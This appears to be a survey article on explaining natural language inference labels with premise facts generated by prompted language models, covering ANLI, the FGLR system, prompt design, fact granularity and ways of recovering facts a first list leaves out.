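# Explaining natural language inference decisions with facts generated by prompted language models

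## Natural language inference and the idea of explaining it with facts

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying the relationship between two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the premise rules the hypothesis out, and neutral if neither holds. Researchers also call the task recognising textual entailment, and under that name they often merge contradiction and neutral into a single class, "not entailment".

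*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of each label. "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" entails "A man is touching a truck". A premise in which an adult holds a stick contradicts the hypothesis that an adult is walking away empty-handed. A premise in which a woman stands behind a child on a swing is neutral towards the hypothesis that a young mother is playing with her daughter, because the woman may not be the child's mother.

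The pair counts as entailment even though a man could lean over a truck without touching it, because the standard is ordinary reading rather than strict proof. People therefore disagree about some pairs. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 40 cases in which a large language model's answer differed from the official label in a widely used NLI dataset, and found room for interpretation in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 human annotators chose the same label as the model.

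NLI was for years a standard test of how well a program understands language, on the grounds that entailment and contradiction are central to meaning. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez, 2026) lists healthcare, law and fact-checking among its practical uses. In fact-checking, the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. A reader who sees only the word "contradiction" still has to search the evidence for what contradicts the claim.

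A natural language inference decision can be explained by breaking the premise into facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. A language model writes the facts, a classifier judges each one against the hypothesis, and fixed rules turn those judgements into the label. The fact that determined the label also serves as the explanation, so the reader doesn't have to search the premise for the reason.

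### Right labels for wrong reasons, and ANLI

Explanations matter in NLI partly because a program can get the label right without doing the task. The Stanford NLI dataset (SNLI) holds about 570,000 pairs. People wrote the hypotheses on request, and their word choices can hint at the label. For example, "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model that was given only the hypothesis still got 67% of the labels right.

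In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built ANLI, a dataset designed to resist such shortcuts. A paid writer saw a passage and a target label and wrote a hypothesis to match. A model then predicted the label. If the prediction was correct, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. If it was wrong, two other people checked whether the target label was correct, and a third broke ties. The test sets contain only examples that the model got wrong and the checkers verified.

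The researchers ran three rounds, R1 to R3, each with a stronger opposing model. In R1 the writers faced BERT, a pretrained text model that the researchers had trained on existing NLI data. In R2 and R3 they faced groups of RoBERTa models, which were more powerful and had also learned from the earlier rounds. The passages in R1 and R2 came from Wikipedia, and R3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles. Writers needed 3.4 attempts on average in R1 and 6.4 in R3. A RoBERTa model trained on all three rounds plus older datasets scored 73.8% on the R1 test set, 48.9% on R2 and 44.4% on R3, where guessing gives 33%.

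The format of ANLI matters as much as its difficulty, because each premise is a passage of several sentences and the hypothesis is a single sentence, so most of the premise is usually irrelevant to the hypothesis. In one R3 passage, a goose runs onto a rugby field during play, collides with a player and is escorted away while the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. Only the clause about the chanting is needed to label the pair as entailment. The model that the writer was trying to fool answered "neutral", but that answer doesn't show whether the model overlooked the clause or misread it.

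### Plausible and faithful explanations

A program that gave a reason for its label would help here, provided the reason was the real one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for separating two qualities that people in the field often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that led the model to its decision.

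Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of its input as the "reasons" for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system got its answers. So neither users' approval nor an improvement in their work is evidence of faithfulness. The case that worries Jacovi and Goldberg most is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has no connection to the prediction.

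In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) still uses both terms and adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its user reach a goal. Sun also repeats the warning that a readable but unfaithful explanation can hide a model's failures and give people unfounded confidence.

There are broadly two ways to explain a decision. The first is to generate the explanation after the decision is made. For instance, a developer might train an extra component on human-written reasons to produce a similar reason for each label. The component learns to imitate how people write reasons, but nothing in its design ties its text to the decision. The second way is to build the decision out of parts that a person can read, so that the label depends only on those parts.

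Atomic inference systems split an input into pieces, or atoms, make a separate hard decision about each one, and derive the overall label from those decisions by fixed rules. A hard decision is a definite verdict rather than a score to be averaged with the others. Anyone who has the verdicts and the rules can recompute the label by hand.

Jacovi and Goldberg would not accept this based on the design alone, because they treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to be tested. They point to attention weights (the numbers by which a neural network weighs parts of its input), which researchers took for explanations until later work cast doubt on them. Atomic inference is safer because it guarantees only the step from the verdicts to the label. It does not explain how the classifier reaches each verdict.

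### From written reasons to generated facts

*e-SNLI* adds human explanations to SNLI, and *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) calls it the first significant step toward explainable NLI. Camburu and colleagues had 6,325 crowd workers highlight the words that mattered in each pair and then write an explanatory sentence using them. For the man at the truck, the explanation is that leaning over a pickup truck implies touching it. The researchers graded a sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of just under 10% overall and about twice that for entailment pairs.

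They then trained models to write such explanations either after or before choosing the label. A model that chose the label first scored 83.96% on SNLI, close to the 84.01% scored by the same model without explanations. But in a hand check of 100 test pairs, only about 35% of its explanations were correct among the pairs it had labelled correctly. In the reverse order, one network wrote an explanation and another chose the label from that explanation alone. About 64% of the explanations were correct in the better variant, but its accuracy fell to 81.71%.

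With the reversed order, the decision appears to be based on text that people can read, and Camburu and colleagues saw this as a reason for more trust. But they also observe that the wording of an explanation usually shows which label it supports, and a network given only the human explanations recovered the label 97% of the time. The content alone would not always be enough, since "A woman is a person" can support an entailment in one pair and a contradiction in another. The network that writes the explanation sees the whole pair, so it may in effect choose the label first and convey it through its phrasing.

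Free-text explanations are also hard to grade. Camburu and colleagues used a standard measure of word overlap between their workers' explanations and found so little agreement that they abandoned automatic scoring. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* notes that later researchers have mostly compared samples of 50 to 100 examples by hand.

In *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022) split the hypothesis into spans, which are runs of consecutive words, instead of using written reasons. In their example, the premise describes a man in a black wetsuit walking out of the water, and the hypothesis adds that he is carrying a surfboard. The system splits the hypothesis into "a man", "in a wetsuit", "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard". If the premise contradicts any span, the pair is a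 contradiction. If it contradicts none but at least one span is neutral, the pair is neutral. If every span follows from the premise, the pair is an entailment. Here the surfboard span is neutral, so the pair is labelled neutral, and the reader can see which span led to that label.

The system learned this from labels on whole pairs, without span labels, and kept nearly all of its accuracy on SNLI. The researchers also compared its verdicts with the words that the *e-SNLI* workers had highlighted and found good agreement. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, that comparison is evidence only of plausibility, because it measures the system against human opinion. The argument for faithfulness depends on the rules.

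Spans of the hypothesis are less helpful when the premise is long. They show which part of the claim failed, but the reader still has to find the part of the passage responsible. For an entailment they single out nothing, because every span is entailed. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023) therefore divided the premise instead, using generated facts as the atoms. There are two versions of their work, with different set-ups and numbers. The first, *Logical Reasoning for Natural Language Inference Using Generated Facts as Atoms*, dates from May 2023. The second, *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*, appeared at the EMNLP conference in November 2024.

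Facts divide a premise more finely than sentences do. In the 2024 version, an ANLI premise has 3.0 sentences on average and yields 4.7 facts. Generating facts introduces a new kind of error, because the model can leave something out or make something up, whereas splitting a sentence into spans keeps all its words.

In the 2023 version, Stacey and colleagues present the decisive facts as natural language explanations and stress that the system can be trained without human-written ones. This avoids much of the writing work behind *e-SNLI*, which required half a million sentences. The system still needs labelled pairs and a handful of fact lists written by a person as examples for the language model.

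### Few-shot prompting

The language model learns the task only from those sample lists. Few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, means putting a few worked examples into a model's prompt, followed by a new case, and letting the model continue the pattern. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the examples as a pattern that maps inputs to outputs. The model's weights don't change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The method is called one-shot when the prompt has a single example and zero-shot when it has only an instruction. Brown and colleagues usually gave their model, GPT-3, between 10 and 100 examples.

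An obvious approach is to prompt a model for the NLI label directly. Brown and colleagues did this with GPT-3 and listed ANLI among the tasks on which it performed poorly. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues did the same with newer Llama and Mistral base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Including one example in the prompt raised accuracy well above the zero-shot level, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. The best of these models reached no higher than 70% accuracy on R3 of ANLI.

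Stacey and colleagues instead used the prompted model only as the generator, to write the facts, and had a much smaller classifier judge them. In the 2024 version, they explain that language models were good at listing facts but prone to error when deciding what a fact entails. This division of labour depends on that assessment, which was of the models of the time.

### The whole pipeline on one example

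The 2023 version illustrates the pipeline with a passage about Ernest Jones, a British jeweller, and the hypothesis that the first Ernest Jones store was in Europe.

The generator receives the passage and four worked examples, each consisting of another premise and its list of facts, but not the hypothesis. It writes six facts, the third of which is that the first store was in Oxford Street, London.

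The classifier then compares each fact separately with the full hypothesis and makes a fact-level decision: the fact contradicts the hypothesis, entails it, or does neither. The third fact entails the hypothesis because a store in Oxford Street is a store in Europe. The fact does not mention Europe, so the classifier has to supply that geography itself.

The last step uses rules to choose the label. If any fact contradicts the hypothesis, the label is contradiction. Otherwise, if any fact entails it, the label is entailment, and if no fact does either, the label is neutral. No fact contradicts the claim about Europe and the third fact entails it, so the label is entailment and the third fact is the explanation. If the hypothesis had placed the first store in Asia, the same fact would have contradicted it. If the hypothesis had been about the colour of the shop front, presumably no fact would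 have settled it, and the label would have been neutral.

Two systems follow this procedure but use different classifiers. The baseline, FactAI, judges each fact with an ordinary NLI classifier trained on whole premises. Stacey and colleagues propose Fact-Generated Logical Reasoning (FGLR), whose classifier is trained on the generated facts.

The correct label can depend on how the generator words its facts. Stacey and colleagues also had it write a second list for the Ernest Jones passage, using different examples in the prompt, and this added one new fact: "Ernest Jones has a store in Oxford Street, London". They describe it as nearly identical to the third fact, but it omits the word "first", and a company with a store in London could have opened its first one anywhere. Based on that fact alone, the right label would be neutral.

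## Prompting a model to list what the premise states

Only the examples in the prompt differed between the two Ernest Jones lists. In the 2023 version, Stacey and colleagues print the prompt for their first list. It contains very little instruction, with no definition of a fact and no rules. It gives four worked examples, each consisting of a premise, the line "List all the facts we explicitly know from the premise:", and a numbered list of facts. The prompt ends with the new premise and the same line, so the natural continuation is another numbered list.

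The generator was text-curie-001, a mid-sized model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The prompt leaves out the hypothesis, so one list can serve every hypothesis that ANLI's annotators wrote for the same passage.

### The Parma example

One of the four examples is a two-sentence passage about the trolleybuses of Parma, in northern Italy. The table shows the six facts listed for it, each beside the words it came from.

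| Words in the premise | Fact in the worked example |
|---|---|
| Italian: "Rete filoviaria di Parma" | The Parma trolleybus system is called Rete filoviaria di Parma in Italian |
| forms part of the public transport network | The Parma trolleybus system is part of the public transportation network in Parma |
| the city and "comune" of Parma | The Parma trolleybus system is in the city and comune of Parma |
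| the region of Emilia-Romagna | Parma is in the region of Emilia-Romagna, in Northern Italy |
| In operation since 1953 | The Parma trolleybus system has been in operation since 1953 |
| the system presently comprises four urban routes | The Parma trolleybus system currently has four urban routes |

The second sentence of the passage refers only to "the system", but both facts drawn from it give the full name, because the classifier reads each fact separately and "It has four routes" would be useless on its own. The list has one claim per line and adds nothing from outside the passage, such as what a trolleybus is. It does reword the passage freely, for example by changing "comprises" to "has".

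The generator learned to use full names. The 2024 version prints a premise about an album by the Australian singer Marina Prior. Two sentences in the premise begin with "The album", but all three facts in the generator's first list begin with the album's title, *Aspects of Andrew Lloyd Webber*.

The fourth Parma fact sets a less helpful pattern because its subject is the city, not the trolleybuses. Together with the third fact, it implies that the trolleybuses run in northern Italy, but no single fact states this. Since the rules apply to one fact at a time, the classifier would need to have already learned where Parma is.

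### Flaws in the other examples

The other three examples cover a college football team's 1947 season, the television programme *Dancing With the Stars* and the journalist Wallace Terry. Some of their facts don't follow the pattern of the Parma list. One line gives both the football team's conference record and its overall record. Another states that *Dancing With the Stars* is in season 24 and that the season is almost over.

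The television example has worse problems. One fact says a contestant was eliminated "last week", which is unclear without the article's date. Another, "Final results will be provided later", doesn't specify which results and goes slightly beyond the passage, which only tells readers to check back for them.

Flaws like these can spread to the output. The generated lists in the 2023 version include some oversized facts. For a passage about the Greek singer Sakis Rouvas, one "fact" is nearly the whole first sentence, and the list repeats its parts as separate facts. The model might have done this anyway, but correcting four short lists takes little work, so there is little reason to leave the flaws in.

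### Keeping to what the passage states

The instruction uses the word "explicitly" so that the generator leaves inferences, such as the step from Oxford Street to Europe, to the classifier. If the generator listed such inferences, a reader would have to check them against the passage before trusting the list.

A model prompted to list what the premise states can still add information that isn't there. For a premise about the children's programme *The Magic Roundabout*, one generated fact gives a total of 192 episodes, a number that the premise doesn't contain.

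Later prompts spell out the restriction. *FactReasoner* (2025), which checks long answers from language models, uses a prompt with eleven numbered instructions as well as examples. It forbids any information beyond what the paragraph explicitly states and asks the model to reuse the paragraph's own words where possible. Close wording makes a fact easier to trace to its place in the passage. Another instruction is to leave any false information in the paragraph uncorrected. NLI needs the same rule because the label depends on the premise as written. If a premise gives the wrong year for a battle, a generator that corrects the year can turn an entailment into a contradiction.

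### How much one fact should hold

The rule of one piece of information per fact doesn't specify how large a piece can be. ANLI premises average 4.7 facts each, or roughly three facts for every two sentences. According to the 2023 version, 14.5% of the premises are a single sentence. A system that works sentence by sentence can't narrow those down.

Most later work splits text for a different purpose, which is fact-checking. Fact-checking tools split the text being checked, such as a chatbot's answer, and then look for evidence about each piece. In NLI terms, they divide the hypothesis. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) also divides the hypothesis, and it describes the work of Stacey and colleagues as focused mainly on the premise.

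Because of this difference, combining two claims does more harm in a piece of a hypothesis than in a premise fact. If one of the claims in a hypothesis piece is false, the whole piece fails, including the true claim. But a premise fact with two claims, such as the line with both football records, still entails a hypothesis about either one, and the explanation is just longer than necessary.

Splitting a premise too finely is riskier than splitting it too coarsely, because one fact has to entail the entire hypothesis. One sentence in the Marina Prior passage gives both the album's release in November 1992 and its peak at number 23 in the charts. The generator put these into separate facts, and neither is enough to support the hypothesis that the album hit number 23 in 1992. The double claims in the prompt may therefore be less of a handicap than they look, and stricter splitting could make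 matters worse.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, illustrate this problem in fact-checking with a sentence that puts the population of France at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding the overseas departments. One existing tool splits the date and the exclusion into separate claims, leaving a bare claim about 64.5 million people. Another keeps everything in one claim, so a wrong year would make the whole claim false. TriQua stores the core claim and attaches the date and the exclusion to it as labelled qualifiers. A verifier can then reject the year and accept the rest. Premise facts could take the same form, which would let the classifier read the core claim together with its qualifiers.

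A prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), which concerns answers based on retrieved documents, uses a simpler rule. It tells the model to split a conjunction when the parts could receive different verdicts. It also requires each claim to preserve dates, quantities, negation and time frame. A similar requirement for words of order might have kept the "first" in the Ernest Jones list. But the prompt also tells the model to omit hedges, which would be a mistake in NLI. If the premise is that a bridge may close, a fact without the "may" would wrongly entail that it will.

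Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, measured how splitting text too finely or too coarsely affects fact-checking. They scored the final verdicts by macro-F1, which gives supported and unsupported text equal weight, and averaged the results over six test settings. Using a prompt from FActScore, a 2023 tool for checking generated biographies, a small Llama model wrote about 11 claims for a single sentence, and the verdicts scored 65.5. Some of the claims were trivial, such as that 12 February 2025 is a date. Another system, DyDecomp, produced fewer than two pieces per text on average and scored 65.9. The researchers' own model wrote about 2.4 claims per sentence and scored 71.8. These figures come from dividing the hypothesis, so they don't give the right size for a premise fact, but trivial premise facts would also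 add needless processing time for the classifier.

### Whether a fact makes sense by itself

Replacing pronouns with names isn't always enough. In one case from the 2024 version, the hypothesis is that Shostakovich may have been lying about his life in his book. The relevant fact is "Some consider the book Testimony to be a fabrication". It contains no pronouns and makes sense alone, but it omits that *Testimony* is Shostakovich's book, so it doesn't entail the hypothesis.

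One possible remedy is to rewrite each sentence to stand alone before splitting it into facts. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, tested this on answers language models had written about videos. They collected 635 sentences with human-written lists of facts and compared those lists with ones from Google's Gemini models.

The best procedure took one sentence at a time, replaced its pronouns with names, and then split it in a separate step. With Gemini-3-Pro, this scored 81.8 out of 100. Skipping the rewriting lowered the score to 79.8, and asking the model to rewrite and split in a single pass lowered it to 78.8. The three procedures ranked in the same order for two other Gemini models when they worked sentence by sentence. But when Gemini-2.5-Flash handled whole answers, the single pass scored slightly higher than the separate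 steps (78.4 against 77.8).

The evidence for rewriting is consistent but modest. The score measures word overlap with the human lists. If a person wrote a name and the model left "she", the model loses points for that word alone, so part of the gain may come almost automatically from replacing pronouns. The experiment doesn't show how many more NLI decisions would be correct. A separate rewriting step also adds a call to the model and another chance for error.

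Adding context can introduce errors. Liu and colleagues compared TriQua with VeriScore, a tool that keeps qualifying details inside each claim. VeriScore's claims were the most likely to make sense on their own, but Liu and colleagues read through them and found that some included context the source didn't support. In NLI, an incomplete fact usually makes the system miss an entailment, while an invented detail can lead it to give a confident wrong label and a false explanation.

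### Choosing the examples and the generator

Three of the prompt's four examples, on Parma, football and Wallace Terry, resemble encyclopaedia entries, so they suit the Wikipedia passages in ANLI's first two rounds well. The fourth, the television item, is closer to the news stories in the third round, but none of the four covers that round's other genres, such as fiction and transcripts. Facts from a transcript need to include who made each claim, or a lawyer's accusation will be presented as something the premise states as true.

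Newer models can manage without examples in the prompt. The *EvoTrustRAG* prompt has only rules and a required output format. Magomere and colleagues tried several prompts on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Their own prompt, which has detailed instructions but no examples, scored 69.2. Of two prompts with examples, VeriScore's scored 69.8 and FActScore's scored 65.5. The kind of splitting a prompt encourages seems to matter more than whether it has examples.

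Stacey and colleagues generated the lists with a weaker model and used text-davinci-003 only for facts written with a particular hypothesis in view, which they found a harder task. Generating facts with GPT-3 cost about 400 US dollars for the whole project, which they give as their reason for concentrating on ANLI. This paid for many short lists, because both the training and test premises need facts.

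Some evidence suggests that the generator doesn't need to be very large. With Magomere and colleagues' prompt, replacing the 8-billion-parameter Llama with the 70-billion-parameter version raised the score from 69.2 to 71.3, but a 405-billion-parameter model did no better, at 71.1. The researchers suggest that increasing size may bring diminishing returns, or that their verifier may be insensitive to finer differences between the lists.

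### The whole premise or one piece at a time

Stacey and colleagues gave the generator the whole premise at once. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, Gemini-3-Pro scored somewhat higher when it split an answer sentence by sentence (81.8) than when it split the whole answer at once (80.1). Both runs included the rewriting step.

Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, found a much larger effect with long documents. They had small language models rephrase hospital notes, either whole or in chunks of about 150 words, and checked which facts were kept. When a Llama model rephrased notes of more than 2,000 words whole, it kept only 31% of the original facts. Working in chunks raised this to 79%. But the share of facts in the new text that were supported by the original fell from 90% to 87%, because the model processed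 each chunk without the rest of the note.

Rephrasing a note differs from listing its facts, but both tasks require a model to carry over every detail. A typical three-sentence ANLI premise would probably fit inside one of those chunks, so splitting it would help little, and the full passage helps the generator work out what "the system" or "the album" refers to. Splitting would be more useful for longer documents, such as contracts or medical records. A reasonable compromise would be to show the model the surrounding text but ask it to list the facts from only one part at a time.

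### Trained decomposers

A developer can also train a model specifically to split text. According to *Atomic-SNLI* (2026), Huang (2025) argues that lists from general-purpose language models are unstable and unreliable. The two Ernest Jones lists are a small example of this instability. Huang instead uses a set of quality scores, DecMetrics, as the reward for training a specialised model, DecModel.

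Magomere and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. They first trained it on about 13,700 decompositions generated by the 405-billion-parameter Llama. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct formatting, for claims that led the verifier to the right verdict, and for claims that passed a quality checklist. The checklist's criteria included keeping necessary qualifiers and adding nothing new.

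Training raised the small model's score from 69.2 to 71.8, slightly above the scores of much larger models given the same prompt. Its lead over the 70-billion-parameter model is less than half a point, but using a smaller model saves computation when there are many documents to process. Three of the researchers also rated the claims without knowing which system had written them, and they rated the trained model above the 405-billion-parameter model on most criteria.

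Without the checklist, a model rewarded only for format and for helping the verifier wrote fewer and coarser claims. It improved on biographies, which resembled its training data, but scored 64.9 on a more varied set of questions, against 68.6 for the untrained model. FGLR instead addresses the same mismatch by leaving the generator unchanged and training the classifier to handle the facts it receives.

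### What current models can do

OpenAI has withdrawn text-curie-001 and text-davinci-003, so Stacey and colleagues had to use GPT-3.5-turbo to write the facts when they extended their tests to two more NLI datasets. Anyone building such a system now also needs a different generator, and the evidence on newer models is encouraging.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, report one of the few human checks of extracted claims. Two of them read 410 claims that Gemini-2.5-Flash had extracted from 15 chatbot answers about people, science and geography. They found that one claim misstated its source, 13 were accurate but needed context, and three claims had been left out. The sample is small, and chatbot answers are probably easy to split into claims because they tend to be clearly written.

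The share of generated facts that follow from the source falls somewhat when the text is harder. In the TriQua experiments, Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, extracted facts from biographies and from longer answers on subjects such as virology and business. Two language models, one of them Qwen3.5 itself, judged whether each fact followed from its source. For the biographies, about 99% did in all three formats tested. For the harder answers, the rate was 91 to 93% for simple triples, 96 to 97% for VeriScore's sentences and 98 to 99% for TriQua's format. So the choice of format still matters with a strong generator, at least when the material is abstract.

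*ReqGenX* (2026) splits software requirements documents into facts. For most combinations of model and dataset, automatic checks found that under 3% of the facts were unsupported, and more than 90% usually passed a test for containing only one claim. The paper also warns that splitting a document this way doesn't preserve everything in it.

Small error rates add up over a list. If 3% of facts were unsupported and the errors were independent, about one ANLI premise in eight would have at least one unsupported fact among its 4.7. ANLI premises are shorter than most of these documents, which should reduce errors, but ANLI's writers chose their hypotheses to be difficult, and a detail that looks minor in a biography may decide the label.

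A developer who switches to a better generator should also regenerate the training lists and retrain the classifier. FGLR's classifier was trained on facts that text-curie-001 wrote. Facts from a newer model may be more accurate but still differ from that training data in length and phrasing.

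## Finding facts that the first list left out

An accurate list of facts can still lead to a wrong label if the generator leaves something out. The classifier never reads the premise, so it can't recover a missing detail.

The Marina Prior passage in the 2024 version of Stacey and colleagues shows how easily a fact list can leave out relevant information. The passage's opening sentence says that the album is the Australian singer Marina Prior's second and features the Melbourne Symphony Orchestra. The generator's first list covers only the release date, the chart position and the gold certification, so it leaves out both the singer and the orchestra. If the hypothesis were that Marina Prior has recorded with an orchestra, the correct label would be entailment. But even if the classifier judged all three facts correctly, the label would be neutral, because none of them is relevant to the hypothesis.

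The rules limit the errors that a missing fact can cause. Adding a fact to a list can change neutral to entailment or contradiction, or entailment to contradiction, but never the reverse. So if the classifier judges every fact correctly, an omission can't make the label wrong for a pair that should be neutral. Omissions mostly turn entailments and contradictions into neutral. The reader then gets no decisive fact, and would have to go back to the premise to notice that one was missing.

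### Joining a second list or extending the first

Stacey and colleagues tried two ways to find the missing facts without using the hypothesis. One was a combined list, which joined the first list to a second that the generator wrote from four different worked examples.

The extended list came from a second prompt, which reused the four examples from the first but removed two or three facts from each. Each example showed a premise, its shortened list, the line "List all the facts missing above:" and the removed facts. The Parma example, which has six facts, would show three or four before the line and the rest after it. The prompt ended with the new premise, its first list and the same line, and the generator then produced candidates for the missing facts.

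The table shows what each list contains for the album.

| Information in the premise | First list | Combined list | Extended list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released in November 1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Peaked at number 23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Certified gold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marina Prior is the singer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Features the Melbourne Symphony Orchestra | No | No | Yes |
| Her second studio album | No | No | No |
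| Prior is Australian | No | No | No |

Extending the first list works better here than generating a second one. The second list has four facts, but two repeat the first list word for word, and the only new information is the singer's name. The extension adds two true facts, one about the singer and one about the orchestra.

Neither remedy produces a single fact that combines the year and the chart position, which the passage's actual hypothesis requires. To produce one, the model needs to be given the hypothesis when it generates facts.

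### What the extra facts were worth

Over the whole dataset, the combined list instead did better than the extended list. In the 2024 version, the combined list reached 58.6% accuracy on ANLI's validation data and the extended list 58.0%. On the test sets, the combined list scored 59.0%, while the extended list and a single plain list both scored 58.4%. Adding a second list gave only about 19 more correct answers on the 3,200 test pairs.

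The 2023 version has the same ranking. Averaged over five runs, validation accuracy is 56.02% for the combined list and 55.66% and 55.44% for extended versions of the two single lists. This version also separates the effect of extra facts in training from their effect at inference, when the trained system labels new pairs.

| Facts used in training | Same facts at inference | Both lists at inference |
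|---|---|---|
| First list | 55.33% | 55.87% |
| Second list | 55.44% | 56.56% |
| Combined list | 56.02% | 56.02% |

The classifier did better with both lists at inference, whichever single list it was trained on. The best result came from training on the second list alone. Stacey and colleagues suggest that overlapping facts may be a drawback in training, but the classifier trained on the first list did slightly worse than the one trained on both. A safer conclusion is that training doesn't require a second list. Leaving it out saves a good deal of money, because the training data contains far more premises than the test data.

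In 2023, Stacey and colleagues read the facts for 119 pairs from the R1 test set. Even with the combined list, five pairs (4.2%) lacked a fact essential to the label, and in three (2.5%), an incorrect fact would have produced the wrong label. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that missing facts were still at least as harmful as incorrect ones.

In one pair, the hypothesis is that the boxer Javier Torres was born in Mexico. The first list has six facts and the second has five, with three in common. Neither gives his birthplace, Artesia, California, but both state that he is a member of the Mexican Olympic team. A classifier could easily treat that as support for the hypothesis, so the omission might lead to a false entailment and a misleading explanation.

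### Why extension may produce false facts

In the 2024 version, Stacey and colleagues attribute the weak result of extension to more hallucinated facts, meaning facts that the premise doesn't support. The prompt is probably one reason for this, because all four of its worked examples have something missing from the first list, and none shows a complete list followed by "none". A model that continues the pattern will add to a complete list too, even though there are no true facts left to add. This explanation is inferred from the design of the prompt and was not measured.

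Later work makes the inference more plausible. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave language models lists of words meant to fit a definition and asked the models to correct them. Some lists were complete, some contained two wrong words, and some lacked two correct ones. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, found 71% and 86% of the wrong words but only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. They also added about one word to each complete list. A 72-billion-parameter version found 38% of the missing words but added more than five words to each complete list.

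Some of those additions may have been right, because the reference dictionary leaves out some synonyms. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a checkable rule, such as "contains a double letter", and showed all 15 candidate words. This is closer to NLI, where the premise contains everything that belongs on the list. The reviewer, GPT-5.1, proposed additions to 54% of the complete lists and recovered 64% of the missing words. The difference was too small to rule out chance, so a proposed addition was only weak evidence that a word was missing.

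The model does add facts to lists that are already complete. It did so even when given only a general request for repairs, so the four examples in the extension prompt may only strengthen an existing tendency. Replacing one of those examples with a complete list and the answer "none" would be an easy way to test this.

### Asking a model what is missing

Comparing a list with its source is hard for a model even when it can see both. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then showed 14 models the original and shortened versions and asked for the missing lines. The best average score was 71.2 out of 100, on a measure that also penalises naming lines that are still there. Three of the models scored at least 86 when asked to spot inserted lines in poems and code.

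The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. If that holds for fact lists, extending the first list becomes less reliable as that list improves. Fact lists should be harder to compare anyway, because they reword the premise.

The problem seen in the 2025 models persists in later work on medical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed single facts from notes on consultations and had language models score the notes against the transcripts. Across eight designs, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling a flawed note from its intact version when the flaw was added or altered content, but 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission, where 0.5 is chance. Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text in the note.

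Changing the wording or taking votes didn't fix this. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking the note for each one helped. A pipeline built this way flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt following the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both methods still missed most omissions, but the result suggests why writing a second list might work better than extending the first. The generator writes the second list from the premise without being asked to find a gap, and any fact that appears only in that list is one the first list left out.

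Two experiments on extraction also cast doubt on having a model revise its own output, though neither was specifically about missing facts. In *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), models extracted claims from social media posts and then refined them, but in many cases the unrefined claims were closer to the human-written ones. In *Self-Refinement Strategies for LLM-based Product Attribute Value Extraction* (2025), GPT-4o corrected some of its errors but introduced others, with no significant gain for the extra cost.

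### Extension with safeguards

Developers still use the idea. *post-graph-rag* (2026), a system that turns documents into a graph of entities and their relations, calls it "gleaning". After a first pass, the system shows the model everything found so far and prompts it for only what it missed. The stated reason is that a single pass reliably misses items in dense prose. Automatic checks then drop any record that is malformed or gives only a vague relation. *A Dynamic Self-Evolving Extraction System* (2026) also includes a prompt for missed relations, with instructions not to repeat earlier ones or infer anything unstated.

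*Fact in Fragments* (2025) describes a system that extracts facts from a claim one at a time and stops when they cover the claim. The extension prompt had no such stopping rule. But a model deciding when to stop would have to judge whether any facts were missing, so it would run into the same difficulty.

A more promising approach is to identify what is missing before asking a model to supply it. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for facts extracted from chatbot answers. A word-matching program marks the parts of the answer that no extracted fact contains. Three language models then judge whether each part expresses a missing relation of time, cause or condition, and a positive judgment from any one of them is enough to flag it. If no other fact already covers the flagged part, a model writes the missing fact.

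This cut the average number of missing facts per answer from 1.22 to 0.76. GPT-4o counted the missing facts and was also one of the three judges, which might have favoured the method, but the figure was the same without GPT-4o as a judge. The count covers only relations between sentences, so it wouldn't include an omission like the missing singer.

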